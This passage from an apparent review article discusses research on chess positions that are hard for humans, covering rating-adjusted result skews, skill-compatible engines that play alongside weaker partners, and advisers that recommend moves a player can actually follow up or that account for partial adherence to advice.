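Skews of this size could matter to someone choosing between moves that an engine rates as equal. If one move leads to a position that favours the player by 5 points and the other to one that favours the opponent by 5, the choice makes a difference of 10 points, about the same as facing an opponent rated 100 rating points lower. Few of the common opening positions in Park's data have skews large enough to produce the 13-point difference between the invented moves A and B for the club player.

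Park illustrates the high-skew positions with three sharp examples and three quiet ones. One sharp example, from the Italian Four Knights opening, involves a tactic called the fork trick. Black captures a pawn with a knight and lets White take the knight, because a pawn advance then attacks two white pieces at once and wins one of them. In the three sharp positions, results differ from the ratings-based prediction by 8 to 18 points.

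One quiet position comes from the Giuoco Pianissimo, Italian for "very quiet game", in which both sides bring out their pieces with little immediate conflict. The three quiet positions have skews of between 8 and 11 points, which are harder to explain because neither side has an obvious tactic to miss.

The skews are similar, but not identical, for players of different strengths. Park calculated them separately for games with an average rating below 1500, between 1500 and 1800, and above 1800. Any two groups favoured the same side in 64% to 68% of positions. Much of the disagreement is noise from smaller samples. After a correction for this noise, the slopes between groups ranged from 0.74 to 0.94, so a skew measured on all players is a reasonable guide for most of them.

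### The disfavoured side thinks longer

Park also used the clock readings in the game records to measure how long players thought in these positions. Players think longer when they have more time, so Park standardised the times to give both sides of the comparison the same mix of time limits and move numbers.

In the high-skew positions, players on the disfavoured side averaged 4.2 standardised seconds on their next move, compared with 2.5 for players on the favoured side. Players in nearly unskewed positions from the same openings averaged 3.2. The disfavoured side had long thinks on 12.0% of moves, compared with 5.3% for the favoured side. Barthelemy's Chess960 study compared thinking time with a calculated score, whereas this comparison relates thinking time to the results of real games.

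Slow players do not seem to explain the effect. When Park compared each player's time with the same player's average in the other equal positions, 84% of the effect remained. The result also barely changed when Park took the thinking times from one half of the month and the skews from the other, so it does not depend on players who happened to think for a long time and lose in the same game.

Thinking longer could cause losses by using up the clock. But one extra second rarely decides a game, and the effect was about as strong in classical games, where a second makes almost no difference. Park did not measure whether the disfavoured side also spent more time on later moves, so the total time lost could be larger. Park also did not check whether that side chose worse moves.

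### Sharpness and variation entropy

Park also compared the 71 high-skew positions with the others on six measures of sharpness, all calculated from Stockfish's analysis. One measure converts the engine's evaluations of its four best moves into probabilities and calculates their entropy, or average uncertainty. The entropy is 2 bits when all four moves are equally good and lower when one or two are better than the rest.

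A randomly chosen high-skew position has lower entropy on this measure than a randomly chosen ordinary one about 65% of the time. The evaluation of high-skew positions also tends to change more as the search gets deeper, which is typical of tactical positions. But the gap between the best and second-best moves does not distinguish the two sets.

Two invented positions show how the entropy can differ when the gap does not:

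| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Four best moves, in centipawns relative to the best | 0, −10, −20, −30 | 0, −10, −200, −300 |
| Gap between first and second | 10 | 10 |
| Entropy over the four moves | 1.99 bits | 1.42 bits |
| Barthelemy's formula, scale of 50 | 0.86 bits | 0.86 bits |

In position 1, a player can choose any of the four moves without much harm. In position 2, only two moves are good, so a player who overlooks both will play a bad one. Barthelemy's two-move formula does not distinguish between these positions. Park's finding therefore suggests that the third and fourth moves contain useful information.

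The finding does not directly contradict variation entropy, because Park did not calculate Barthelemy's score. That score covers a whole line, while Park's covers a single position, even though Park calls the four-move version "principal-variation entropy". The high-skew positions have fewer bits than the rest on Park's score, but Barthelemy treats a high number of bits as a sign of difficulty only on the whole-line score.

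Finding low variation entropy in high-skew positions would not refute Barthelemy's score. Skew has a direction and depends on the difference between the two sides' difficulties, whereas variation entropy adds them together. A line that requires 4 bits from White and 4 from Black has a total of 8 bits but should favour neither player. One that requires 3 bits from White and none from Black has a total of only 3 bits but should favour Black.

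A fairer comparison would use the Chess960 study's asymmetry, which is Black's bits minus White's. If those bits reflect how hard each side is for humans to play, positions with a positive asymmetry should tend to have a positive skew. Park has published the positions and their skews, so anyone with an engine could check this.

Sharpness is a weak guide to the skew. Among the ordinary positions, none of Park's sharpness measures predicted its size. The measures also don't indicate whether a sharp position favours White or Black.

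### Preparation as a rival explanation

The main objection is that the players chose these positions. Yang (2018) points out in *Removing Skill Bias from Gaming Statistics* that the win rate after a move partly reflects the skill of the people who play it. Park's correction adjusts for general skill, as measured by ratings, but not for knowledge of a particular line.

Suppose a position is equally hard for both sides, but most people who reach it as Black have studied it beforehand and most of their opponents have not. Black would then score better than the ratings predict. This skew would appear in both groups of accounts and again the following June, because new players would study the same line. Subtracting the family average would not remove it if players had prepared one line within the family. *Quantifying human performance in chess* gives some reason to expect this kind of selection.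 It reports signs that experts steer their games towards certain main openings, perhaps the ones they specialise in.

The thinking times are also compatible with this explanation. Players on the favoured side took 2.5 seconds, compared with 3.2 for players in unskewed positions, as one would expect if the favoured players were repeating moves they knew while their opponents had to work out a reply.

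Preparation could easily be strong enough to produce the skews. In *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009), expert players worked on positions from their own specialist openings and from others. In their own openings, they performed about as well as players whose general skill was one standard deviation higher. Chassy and Gobet (2011), in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, put one standard deviation at 200 rating points. If a quarter of the Black players in a position had this advantage and none of the White players did, Black would play about 50 points above its ratings on average, which corresponds to a skew of 5 points.

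The players in that experiment were experts, and most of the amateurs in Park's data probably know less about their openings. Chassy and Gobet examined 76,562 tournament games and found that stronger players knew more opening moves. If preparation were the main cause of the skews, we might expect larger skews among stronger players. Park found slightly smaller ones, averaging 2.4 points for players rated above 1800 and 2.8 points for those below 1500. This is only weak evidence against preparation, because stronger players also draw more often, which brings results closer together whatever the cause of the skew.

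Chess960 offers an indirect comparison, since players can prepare little for it. In *The Best Starting Positions In Freestyle Chess*, CoachJKane analysed more than 21 million Chess.com games and found that White's average score ranged only from 49.5% to 51.7% across the 960 starting positions. With just over 20,000 games per position, chance alone would produce a range about that wide, so the starting positions may hardly differ for human players.

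This is what one would expect if preparation caused the skews in standard chess, but also if the skews came from specific problems that arise only after several moves. Players can reach many different kinds of game from a starting position, and an average over all those games could hide large skews in individual lines.

*Discovering the best Chess960 variation* (2023) came closer to Park's method by checking whether a starting position's past results on Lichess predicted its later ones, and found that they did not. However, the later results for the positions it lists come from only about 500 games each, so their typical error is about 2 percentage points. That is as large as the usual skew in Park's data, so the test would probably have missed skews of that size.

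### Assigning positions at random

Park proposes a companion study that could separate the two explanations. It would randomly assign people to play both sides of a position instead of letting them choose, and its plan would be registered in advance. This should shrink or remove any skew that comes from specialists choosing their favourite lines, leaving the skew that comes from the position itself. No results from this study had appeared by early December 2026.

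Such a study would need many games, because a single game's result depends on much more than the opening. An 80% chance of detecting a 5-point skew in one position would require about 750 games from that position, and a 2-point skew would require about 4,700. Researchers could realistically test some of the high-skew positions individually, but would have to pool the results for typical ones.

Engines could easily supply the games, and they don't choose their openings or prepare for them. Flick and colleagues used engine games in their experiments but warn that a weakened engine makes different mistakes from a person. They conclude that claims about which openings suit people at a given level need evidence from human players, for example from games with randomly assigned openings.

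Random assignment would not remove every effect of preparation. If many players know the fork trick and few know White's best answer to it, Black would still do better. The experiment would then measure how hard the position is for players with today's knowledge, rather than for two people who had never seen it.

The cause of a skew also affects what an engine should recommend. Suppose Black scores well in a line only because specialists play that side. A club player who played it as Black on an engine's advice would lack the specialists' knowledge and could not expect their results. But as White, the player would still have to face those specialists, so White's poor score would be a valid reason to avoid the line.

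## Engines trained to play alongside weaker partners

Many people must play a position before results from human games can show that it favours one side. An engine with a model of a weaker player could look for suitable positions in a new game. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) tested whether a strong engine can choose moves that a much weaker teammate can build on. They call an engine skill-compatible if a weaker player can take over from it at any point and still do well.

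### Two games for mixed teams

In both test games, each side consists of a strong engine and a weak one. The weak engine is usually Maia 1100, the original Maia network for players rated around 1100, who are stronger than only about a fifth of Lichess players. The standard strong engine is a small version of Leela, which still plays at a superhuman level.

In the first game, stochastic tag team, a fair coin decides before every move which of the two teammates plays it, and they cannot consult each other. The strong engine has to allow for a weak move by its partner at any time, and it may also benefit from one by the weak opponent.

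In the invented example of moves A and B, suppose the club player is the engine's partner, a coin flip decides which of them plays next, and that next move decides the result. After move A, the engine would score 0.70 and the club player 0.45, so the team averages 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.575. After move B, the team averages 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.59. Move B is therefore slightly better for the team, although move A is better for the engine alone. The difference is small because the engine plays the follow-up half the time. A player who takes ordinary advice has to continue alone, so a hard-to-follow move does more harm there than in the tag-team game.

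The second game, hand and brain, is also popular with human players. The brain names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the hand chooses a move with a piece of that type. Here the strong engine is always the brain and Maia is the hand. Maia picks its move at random according to its predicted probabilities, so the brain cannot predict its move with certainty. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he is the brain for a weaker player, he often has a slightly inferior move in mind because it suits his partner better.

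### Three ways to build a compatible engine

The **tree agent** adds a search to Maia and contains no superhuman engine. The search uses Maia's network to choose which moves to explore and to estimate who is winning in the resulting positions. The agent therefore treats every player, including itself, as a player like Maia who can look ahead a little.

The **expector** keeps a separate model of each participant. In the tag-team game, it looks two plies ahead, to the opponents' reply and its own team's next move. Either member of each team might play, so there are four equally likely combinations. The expector simulates all four after each candidate move, uses a strong engine to estimate the chance of winning from each resulting position, and picks the move with the highest average chance. It accounts for weak play only in those two plies, because it relies on the strong engine's estimates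 after that.

In hand and brain, the expector averages over the moves that Maia might make with each type of piece. Suppose the best move on the board is a knight move worth 0.70, but Maia would play it only 40% of the time and otherwise make a knight move worth 0.40. Naming the knight is then worth 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.52. If all the likely bishop moves are worth 0.58, the expector names the bishop.

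The **attuned agent** is a version of Leela that Hamade and colleagues trained further on games between Leela–Maia teams, separately for each of the two games. It does not simulate its partner during play, so anything it learns about Maia is stored in its network. The researchers consider this the most practical of their methods because it is easier to adapt than the tree agent and, unlike the expector, does not need several engines running at every move.

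### Weaker engines, better teammates

Each agent played with Maia against a team of Leela and another copy of Maia. It also played ordinary chess against Leela, without partners. A score of 50% means that the two sides are equal:

| Agent | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% (tag-team version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |
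| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

All three agents beat Leela in both team games but lose heavily to it in ordinary chess. By the Elo formula, the expector's 14% score in ordinary chess puts it about 315 points below Leela, while its 66.5% score in the tag-team game puts it about 120 points above. The tree agent is much weaker in ordinary chess, at around 900 points below Leela.

In the last row, a second Maia takes the strong engine's place and does very badly, so an engine closer to Maia's level does not always work better with Maia.

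Hamade and colleagues also had Maia play without a brain against the Leela–Maia team, and it scored 40%. The score is 50% when Leela names the pieces, because the two teams are then identical, and 60% when the tree agent names them. Replacing Leela with a more compatible brain therefore added about as much as adding Leela to Maia did.

### Helping the partner or tricking the opponent

A team can gain because its own weak member plays better or because the opponents' weak member plays worse. This difference matters for advice because a club player facing a grandmaster needs positions that are easy to play and will gain little from traps, though traps may work well against another club player.

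Hamade and colleagues measured how much each move in the tag-team games lowered the mover's chance of winning. The tree agent lost 1.91 percentage points per move, compared with 1.15 for Leela in the same games, so it gave up 0.76 points on its own moves. But its partner, a copy of Maia, lost 3.57 points per move, while Leela's partner, another copy, lost 4.46, which gave the tree agent's side a gain of 0.89. The expector did much better, giving up 0.21 and gaining 0.84, and the attuned agent gave up 0.26 and gained 0.42. Since both partners are copies of the same network, they must have differed because of the positions they had to play. The difference was largest in positions close to winning, where a weak move can reduce the chance of winning the most.

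To split this difference, the researchers looked for three effects, adjusting for the different positions that the teams faced. Tricking is the extra loss on the opposing Maia's next move. Helping is the reduction in loss when the agent's own partner moves two plies later. An indirect effect appears even when the agent has not just moved, for example because it steered the game towards a certain kind of position long before. The table gives each effect in percentage points, with Leela's effect in the same games in brackets:

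| Effect | Tree | Expector | Attuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking | 0.54 (−0.03) | 1.38 (−0.27) | 0.25 (−0.01) |
| Helping, after a reply by the opposing strong engine | 0.46 (0.15) | 1.88 (0.12) | 0.25 (0.20) |
| Helping, after a reply by the opposing Maia | 0.36 (0.26) | 0.61 (0.30) | 0.21 (0.34) |
| Indirect | 0.56 | −0.18 | 0.37 |

The expector gets its advantage from strong immediate effects, both tricking and helping, and has no useful indirect effect. This fits its design, which considers weak players for only two plies. For the tree and attuned agents, analysis in the paper's supplement suggests that the indirect effect matters more than tricking. The attuned agent shows no clear sign of helping its partner directly.

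The expector helps its partner much less when the opposing Maia has moved in between. Hamade and colleagues think this is because it favors moves that trick that Maia. But the expector cannot choose between helping and tricking case by case, because the coin decides who replies only after the expector has moved. The effect may instead be smaller because the opposing Maia often makes a mistake, which leaves a different position from the one the expector prepared.

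In hand and brain, the obvious way for the brain to help is to name a piece that leads the hand to a better move than it would have played unaided. This happens when Maia, the hand, would have moved the wrong type of piece but finds the brain's intended move once told the right one. Each such correction saves 4 to 6 percentage points. But Maia may also respond to an unexpected piece by choosing a poor move with it, which loses 1 to 2 points. On average, only the expector improved its hand's moves, by 0.3 points. The tree agent made its hand's moves 0.2 points worse, although it was the best brain overall.

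Hamade and colleagues found part of the explanation in the opponents' replies. After the tree agent corrected its hand, the opponents lost 4.8 points on their next move, compared with 3.8 after a correction by Leela. The positions also seem to have been easier for the tree agent's own team. Without a brain, Maia would have lost 3.29 points per move in the positions this team reached and 3.75 in those Leela's team reached. The tree agent's choice of piece did not improve the current move on average, but it led to positions Maia could handle better.

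### Partners who play differently

All these partners were engines imitating people. Hamade and colleagues could not test real players this way, but they did vary the imitation.

The researchers built a second set of agents to play alongside Maia 1900, which was trained on games by much better players than Maia 1100. These agents also worked with Maia 1100, but agents built for Maia 1100 did not always work with Maia 1900. The researchers suspect that the agents built for Maia 1100 play more dubious moves to set traps, which backfire when Maia 1900 does not fall for them. If so, when a player's strength is uncertain, it is better for an engine to overestimate it than to underestimate it.

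Another test used models of 23 individual Lichess players rated between 1400 and 1900. The expector did not have these models, so it used the general Maia model closest to each player's rating. Its median score fell from 66.5% to 53.3%, though it was still clearly ahead of Leela with 18 of the 23 player models. Most of the advantage therefore seems to depend on modeling the partner's particular habits, even when the rating is about right.

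The agents built for Maia failed completely when their partner was a weakened Stockfish that played at Maia 1100's level but made different kinds of mistakes. Agents built for this Stockfish also lost when partnered with Maia. A partner's rating alone is not enough to predict which of an engine's moves the partner can follow up.

### An expert that overestimates the team

The problem also arises when a strong engine only has to choose between two suggestions. In *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025), Maia 1900 and a Leela network of similar strength each proposed a move, and a "manager" chose between them when they disagreed. Playing alone against a weak version of Stockfish, Maia scored 0.40 and Leela 0.35. With a stronger Stockfish searching one ply as manager, the team scored 0.48. Searching up to 15 plies raised this only to 0.50, although a Stockfish of that strength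 would have scored 0.94 playing its own moves.

The suggestions were good enough to allow a higher score. An approximate "oracle" that simulated how the team and its opponent would continue after each move scored 0.80 with the same two advisers. Shoresh and Loewenstein attribute most of Stockfish's difficulty to the "curse of knowledge", meaning that it chooses moves as if it would play the rest of the game itself. A network trained only on the results of the team's games scored 0.54 without seeing the two suggestions.

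This advantage disappeared with stronger Leela networks. Stockfish was the better manager when Leela was moderately stronger, and neither manager improved on Leela alone when the gap in strength was larger. The oracle still produced a large benefit, but from a few decisions that were hard to identify. These teams also contained no people.

### People with an engine as partner

A study of people playing hand and brain with an engine began with eight participants in 2025 and later grew to 21. It changed the rules so that the participant chose before each move whether to be the brain or the hand, and the engine took the other role. *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess*, by Kevin Yang, one of the researchers, describes the first version, in which the engine was Maia at a level of about 1500. Participants had ratings from 400 to 2200 and did not know how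 strong Maia was. The researchers decided against Stockfish because people would have let it name the piece almost every time.

The 21 participants each played one full game. They made 609 moves as the hand and 558 as the brain, and switched roles on about a third of their moves. In interviews, many said they preferred to be the hand when they had too many options, because the engine then narrowed the choice. They tended to become the brain when a mistake would be serious, to limit what the engine could do wrong.

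The players' sense of difficulty did not match an engine-based measure. The researchers calculated each position's "fragility", another score devised by Barthelemy, meant to measure how critical a position is. In the first version of the study, participants had seemed more likely to switch in complex positions, but the larger sample showed no clear difference in fragility before players switched. Their eyes did wander more over the board before a switch, which suggests they were searching or unsure.

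Switching did not lead to better moves. The average loss was 79 centipawns on turns with a switch and 60 on other turns. Switching may have distracted the players, and some described the extra decision as a burden. But players may also have switched when they were already in trouble, so this comparison cannot establish that switching caused the larger losses.

On average, participants rated their trust in the engine 3 out of 6 and their teamwork with it 2.4. The engine named a piece without giving a reason, so participants had to guess what it intended. After an odd choice, some concluded it was incompetent and tried to restrict it, while others assumed it had seen something they had missed. People could react the same way to a strong engine that deliberately names a worse but easier move.

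The teams won 13 games, drew 4 and lost 4, a score of 71%. This does not show that they played better than their members would have alone. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, points out that such a claim requires results for the people alone, the engine alone and the two together. The study also did not compare different engines as partners, so it does not show whether people would do better with a skill-compatible engine than with Leela.

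An experiment could test that by having two evenly matched people play hand and brain against each other, one with the tree agent as the brain and the other with Leela, without telling them which they had. If the tree agent scored 60% with people, as it did with Maia, about 190 games would give an 80% chance of detecting the advantage.

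## Recommending the move the player can follow up

In hand and brain chess, the brain helps its partner on every turn, but a player who asks an engine for a single move has to continue alone. Narayanan and colleagues worked out which move an adviser should recommend in that situation, then tested their answer in simulated games and with real players.

### The rule for a single recommendation

Let π_H be the player's policy and V_H(s) the value under human play of position s. If an adviser picks move a and the player makes every later decision, the expected result is

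Q_H(s, a) = E[r + V_H(s′)]

Here r is any immediate reward and s′ is the position that follows. In chess, r is zero unless the move ends the game, so Q_H(s, a) is usually the value under human play after move a.

A player without advice chooses move a with probability π_H(a|s), which gives the average

V_H(s) = Σ π_H(a|s) × Q_H(s, a)

The gain from a recommendation is the difference between the two:

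gain(s, a) = Q_H(s, a) − V_H(s)

V_H(s) is the same whichever move the adviser picks, so the adviser should recommend the move with the highest Q_H, its value under human play, to get the largest gain. Narayanan and colleagues call this rule Valuemax. V_H(s) is an average of the Q_H values, so it can't be higher than the largest of them. With an accurate model of the player, Valuemax advice therefore never lowers the expected result.

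Stockfish's advice can leave a player with a lower expected score than no advice would. Suppose the club player would pick move A 40% of the time and move B 60% of the time without help. The expected score is then 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.58, or about 0.53. Recommending B raises it to 0.58. Recommending A, as Stockfish does because A has the higher value under perfect play, lowers it to 0.45.

The two rules agree for a perfect player, who always chooses the move that leads to the best result given how they will continue. In reinforcement learning, this property is called Bellman optimality. People often fail to choose that move, even allowing for the mistakes they will make later. Narayanan and colleagues use these failures to find positions where advice would help.

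An adviser that can speak only once per game also has to choose when. With a record of the whole game, it would choose the position with the largest gain. During the game, it has to compare the gain available now with what it could expect by waiting. In the example, recommending B now gains about 0.05. If there were a 50% chance of a later opportunity to gain 0.12, waiting would be slightly better, with an expected gain of 0.06. Narayanan and colleagues identify this as an optimal stopping problem but do not solve it for chess. When they test single recommendations, they take the position as given and compare only the choice of move.

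### The drop in value as a measure of difficulty

The same two values suggest a measure of difficulty:

drop = value under perfect play − value under human play

The drop is 0.25 after move A and 0.02 after move B. Narayanan and colleagues use values under human play to choose moves and to decide when to help, but they do not propose the drop as a measure of difficulty. Using it that way is an inference from the framework. In terms of the drop, their rule is that a harder move is worth recommending only if its advantage under perfect play is larger than its extra drop. Move A's advantage is 0.10 and its extra drop is 0.23, so the adviser should recommend B.

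The drop covers the rest of the game, unlike the expected loss in a single position. However, part of it isn't specific to the position. At an evaluation of +1.00, the expected score is about 0.75 for Stockfish and 0.59 on the Lichess curve, an average drop of 0.16. Comparing a position's drop with the average for positions with the same evaluation shows whether the position is unusually hard.

The opponent's mistakes also reduce the drop. If each player can expect to lose 0.30 through errors over the rest of the game, the losses cancel and the drop is zero, even though the position is hard for both. The drop therefore measures how much harder the position is for one side than for the other. Park's skew estimates something similar from real results, in positions where the engine gives neither side an advantage.

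For the same reason, Valuemax may recommend a trap. Suppose a third move, C, gives the player an expected score of 0.95 if the opponent falls for it and 0.30 if not. If half of club players fall for it, C averages 0.625 against them, which beats B's 0.58. Against a stronger opponent who falls for it one time in five, C averages only 0.43. Whether to recommend C depends on the opponent, so the adviser needs a model of both players.

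### Half a million test positions

In an April 2026 preprint, Narayanan and colleagues further trained an existing Leela network to estimate value under human play. They used 256 million positions from Lichess blitz games from January 2024 to November 2025, sampled evenly across 100-point rating bands. The resulting human move model takes the player's rating as an input and predicts both the next move and the chances of a win, draw or loss.

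The researchers then took 100,000 positions from games at each of five ratings: 800, 1200, 1600, 2000 and 2400. They compared the move the person played, Stockfish's choice and the Valuemax choice. For each of these moves, the model played 64 games from the resulting position, with both sides set to the original player's rating.

Valuemax did better than both alternatives at every rating. Its advantage over Stockfish was more than 2 percentage points at 800 and about 0.3 at 2400. Stronger players are more likely to find the follow-up to Stockfish's move, so they gain less from avoiding that move.

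On the curve Park fitted to blitz games, 2 percentage points correspond to about 20 rating points. That is a small benefit for one game, but it comes from changing one move in a randomly chosen position. In many such positions, the two rules probably recommend the same move, or moves that are about equally good.

The comparison favours Valuemax because the same network chose its moves and played the games that tested them. Suppose the network overestimates how often people miss a certain follow-up. Valuemax will avoid the move that requires it, and when Stockfish recommends that move, the simulated players will miss the follow-up more often than real players would. The simulation will then overstate the benefit of avoiding the move. It shows that the rule works for players who behave like the model, but finding out how well it works for people requires testing it with them.

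### More help makes the engine's move better

Valuemax assumes that the player will receive no more help. If the engine may return on the next turn, a difficult follow-up matters less.

Let q be the chance that the engine supplies the follow-up to move A or B. The expected scores are

- move A: q × 0.70 + (1 − q) × 0.45
- move B: q × 0.60 + (1 − q) × 0.58

Move B is better until q reaches about 0.57, and move A is better above that. This threshold depends on the player. A stronger player who finds the follow-up to A 75% of the time and the follow-up to B 90% of the time would average 0.575 with A and 0.59 with B when playing alone, so A becomes the better recommendation once q exceeds about 0.13.

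Narayanan and colleagues found a similar pattern in complete simulated games. The adviser replaced the player's move whenever the predicted gain exceeded a threshold, so a lower threshold meant more frequent help. Valuemax outperformed Stockfish for players rated 800 as long as the adviser made no more than about half of their moves. For players rated 2400, the limit was about 5%, or two moves in a 40-move game. Above these limits, Stockfish did better. The exact limits are uncertain because each win rate comes from 2,560 games and has a standard error of about 1 percentage point.

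If the player gets help on every move, they make no decisions, so the stronger engine should win more. Valuemax would still avoid lines because a human might mishandle them.

The correct calculation would use the value of the position for the player and adviser together. But this value depends on when the adviser will help and what it will recommend, which is what the calculation is meant to determine. Narayanan and colleagues avoid this circularity by continuing to use the value under human play, an approximation that works best when help is rare. Hamade and colleagues' attuned agent learned from games in which the engine played about half the team's moves, so its training already reflected that amount of help.

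Narayanan and colleagues also examined the positions in which the adviser stepped in when it replaced about 5% of moves. For players rated 800, an exposed enemy king was about 19 percentage points more common in positions where the adviser stepped in than in those where it didn't. For players rated 2400, an exposed king was not among the ten features that differed most between the two groups. The researchers suggest that weaker players need help finishing an attack that stronger players can finish alone. They caution that this comparison only describes the positions, and that the exposed king may not be why the adviser stepped in.

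### Twenty players and 600 games

Testing the rule on people in random positions would take more than 9,000 games under each rule for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point advantage, and about 400,000 for a 0.3-point advantage. Narayanan and colleagues instead chose positions where the model predicted a large benefit, 20 at each of the five ratings. In every one, the model predicted that Valuemax's move would score at least 20 percentage points more than both Stockfish's move and the player's usual choice.

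The researchers recruited 20 players through local chess clubs and converted their ratings from different websites to a common scale. Seven players were rated below 1600, six between 1600 and 2000, and seven between 2000 and 2400. Each played 30 games against the human move model, from positions selected for ratings near their own. Ten games began after the original human move, ten after Stockfish's move and ten after the Valuemax move, in random order. Players had three minutes per game plus two seconds per move.

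Participants rated below 2000 scored significantly better after the Valuemax move than after either alternative. In the lowest-rated group, the difference exceeded 35 percentage points. Participants rated between 2000 and 2400 scored about equally well after the Valuemax and Stockfish moves, although the model had predicted a large advantage for Valuemax there too.

The results below 2000 are good evidence that the effect exists outside the simulation. Some moves that an engine ranks best do leave ordinary players with positions they cannot handle. But a difference of 35 points in specially chosen positions is little guide to the benefit in a typical one, which was 2 or 3 points at most in the simulation. The sessions also took only about an hour, or two minutes per game, so many games were probably decided soon after the recommended move. The study may therefore be better evidence about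 immediate tactical problems than about difficulties that appear much later.

The result for the strongest group probably arises because selecting the positions with the largest predicted benefits also selects those where the model is most wrong about people. Carlson found that a model without search overestimates how often elite players make mistakes they could avoid by calculating. If Narayanan and colleagues' model has a milder version of this problem for players rated 2000 to 2400, it would predict that they mishandle Stockfish's moves when they can actually follow them up. Narayanan and colleagues also suggest that their simulation underestimates the value of Stockfish's advice for strong players.

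The strongest group was also small. Its seven players played ten games each per rule, so the difference between two rules, each with 70 games, has a margin of error of about 16 points. An advantage of 20 points is therefore unlikely, but one of 5 or 10 is still possible. The group was too small to detect the small advantage found in the simulation.

Some of the benefit may also have come from the opponent's mistakes. Valuemax chose its moves using the same model that participants played against, so it may have steered towards positions that this model handles badly. The researchers did not measure how much of the benefit came from these mistakes and how much from easier decisions for the participant, although Hamade and colleagues did measure this for engine teams.

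Participants also could not reject a recommendation, because they first saw the board after the recommended move had been played. This design tests only whether a player can follow up a move, but in practice people have to accept the move first.

### When people follow only part of the advice

Many people do not follow recommendations consistently. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) cites a field experiment in which merchants overrode a decision tool 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by almost 6%. It also cites a World Health Organization finding that long-term adherence to treatment for chronic illness can be as low as 50%. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet ask how an adviser should adapt its recommendations to people's level of adherence, rather than how to raise it.

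Their model describes what a person does as a mixture of two policies:

actual policy = θ × advice + (1 − θ) × usual practice

The adherence level, θ, is the probability that the person follows the advice at each decision. Otherwise, they do what they would normally do. Narayanan and colleagues' model of repeated help has the same mathematical form, except that the adviser decides how often to step in. Their single recommendation corresponds to a θ of 1 for one move and 0 for the rest of the game.

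Grand-Clément and Pauphilet use a small example to show how optimal advice can do harm. In a medical version, a doctor first chooses between a familiar treatment and a new one, which has a benefit of 0.1 in the next period. The doctor then makes a second decision, where the right choice brings a benefit of 1 in every later period and the wrong choice brings none. The doctor always makes this second decision correctly after the familiar treatment, but after the new one the doctor's usual choice is wrong and the advice is right.

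Each period counts half as much as the one before. The familiar treatment is then worth 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 and so on, which adds up to 0.50. The new treatment adds 0.05 if the doctor follows all the advice, for a total of 0.55. An adviser that expects perfect adherence will therefore recommend it. If the doctor follows each recommendation with probability θ, the average result is

0.5 × [θ × (0.1 + θ) + (1 − θ)]

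which gives:

| Adherence level | Average result |
|---|---|
| 0 (usual practice) | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.55 |

Advice that would be best for a doctor who always follows it makes things worse for anyone who follows it less than 90% of the time. Following half the advice is worse than following all or none of it, because the doctor may accept the new treatment and then manage it in the old way.

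For any adherence level strictly between 0 and 1, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet can construct a problem in which optimal advice does worse than no advice by an arbitrarily large margin. They do this by giving later periods more weight, so that a wrong second decision does more harm. This is a worst-case result. When each decision is independent of the next, as with a series of unrelated patients, partial adherence reduces the benefit of advice but does not change which advice is best.

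Their main positive result is that an adviser can avoid the harm by including θ in the calculation. For each possible recommendation, the adviser works out what will happen if the person follows it with probability θ and reverts to usual practice otherwise, both now and at every later step, then recommends the option with the best average result. If the adviser knows θ and the person's usual practice, the average result is never worse than without advice, since the adviser can always recommend what the person would have done anyway. In the example, the adviser recommends the familiar treatment up to a θ of 0.9 and the new one above that.

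The best advice changes in steps as θ rises, and once θ is close enough to 1, it is the same as for someone who always complies. How close θ must be depends on what people do when they ignore the advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet simulated a drug-dosing problem in which the optimal policy gives a low dose to healthier patients and a high dose to sicker ones. If doctors who ignored the advice always gave a low dose, recommending this policy was best only when θ was at least 0.82, and recommending it at lower values lost up to 6.5% of the achievable result. If they always gave a high dose, recommending it was best down to a θ of 0.20, and almost nothing was lost by recommending it below that. An adviser therefore needs to know what people do when they ignore the advice, as well as how often they ignore it.

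If θ is uncertain, planning for its lowest plausible value gives the best guarantee. In chess, however, Hamade and colleagues found that overestimating the partner's skill worked better, perhaps because of traps. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model has no opponent to trap.

### Refusing advice and being unable to carry it out

The adherence model does not depend on why people depart from the advice. This makes it widely applicable, but a single adherence rate can hide very different situations. In the treatment example, an observer could record 50% adherence in each of these cases:

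| What the doctors do | Average result |
|---|---|
| Half follow all the advice and half follow none | 0.53 |
| All follow each recommendation half the time | 0.40 |
| All start the new treatment, but none makes the right second decision | 0.05 |

Without advice, the result would be 0.50. In the first case, the refusals are harmless because the doctors who refuse continue with a treatment they know. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out that the ordinary optimal advice remains best at any adherence level when people follow either all of it or none of it. In the last case, the doctors accept the first recommendation but cannot manage what comes next, like a club player who accepts move A and misses the follow-up. An extension of the model could represent this by letting θ differ between situations, with a value of 1 for the first decision and 0 for the second.

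A good explanation, or some control over the final choice, may persuade a person who distrusts a recommended move to accept it. Neither will help much if the person accepts the move but can't find the next one. That person needs an easier move, more help or practice.

An experiment could measure the two separately by adding a condition to Narayanan and colleagues' study. Some participants would start after the recommended move, as before, and their results would show how well people follow it up. Others would see the move as a suggestion and decide whether to play it. The difference between the groups would show the effect of being free to refuse.

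Models of compliance often consider only whether people follow a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, distinguish people who comply with a recommendation from those who ignore it. They assume that a recommendation affects the outcome only through the person's decision, and note that this assumption fails if the recommendation also changes how the person carries out that decision. It may fail when a player copies an engine's move without understanding it, because the player may follow it up less well than if they had found the move themselves.

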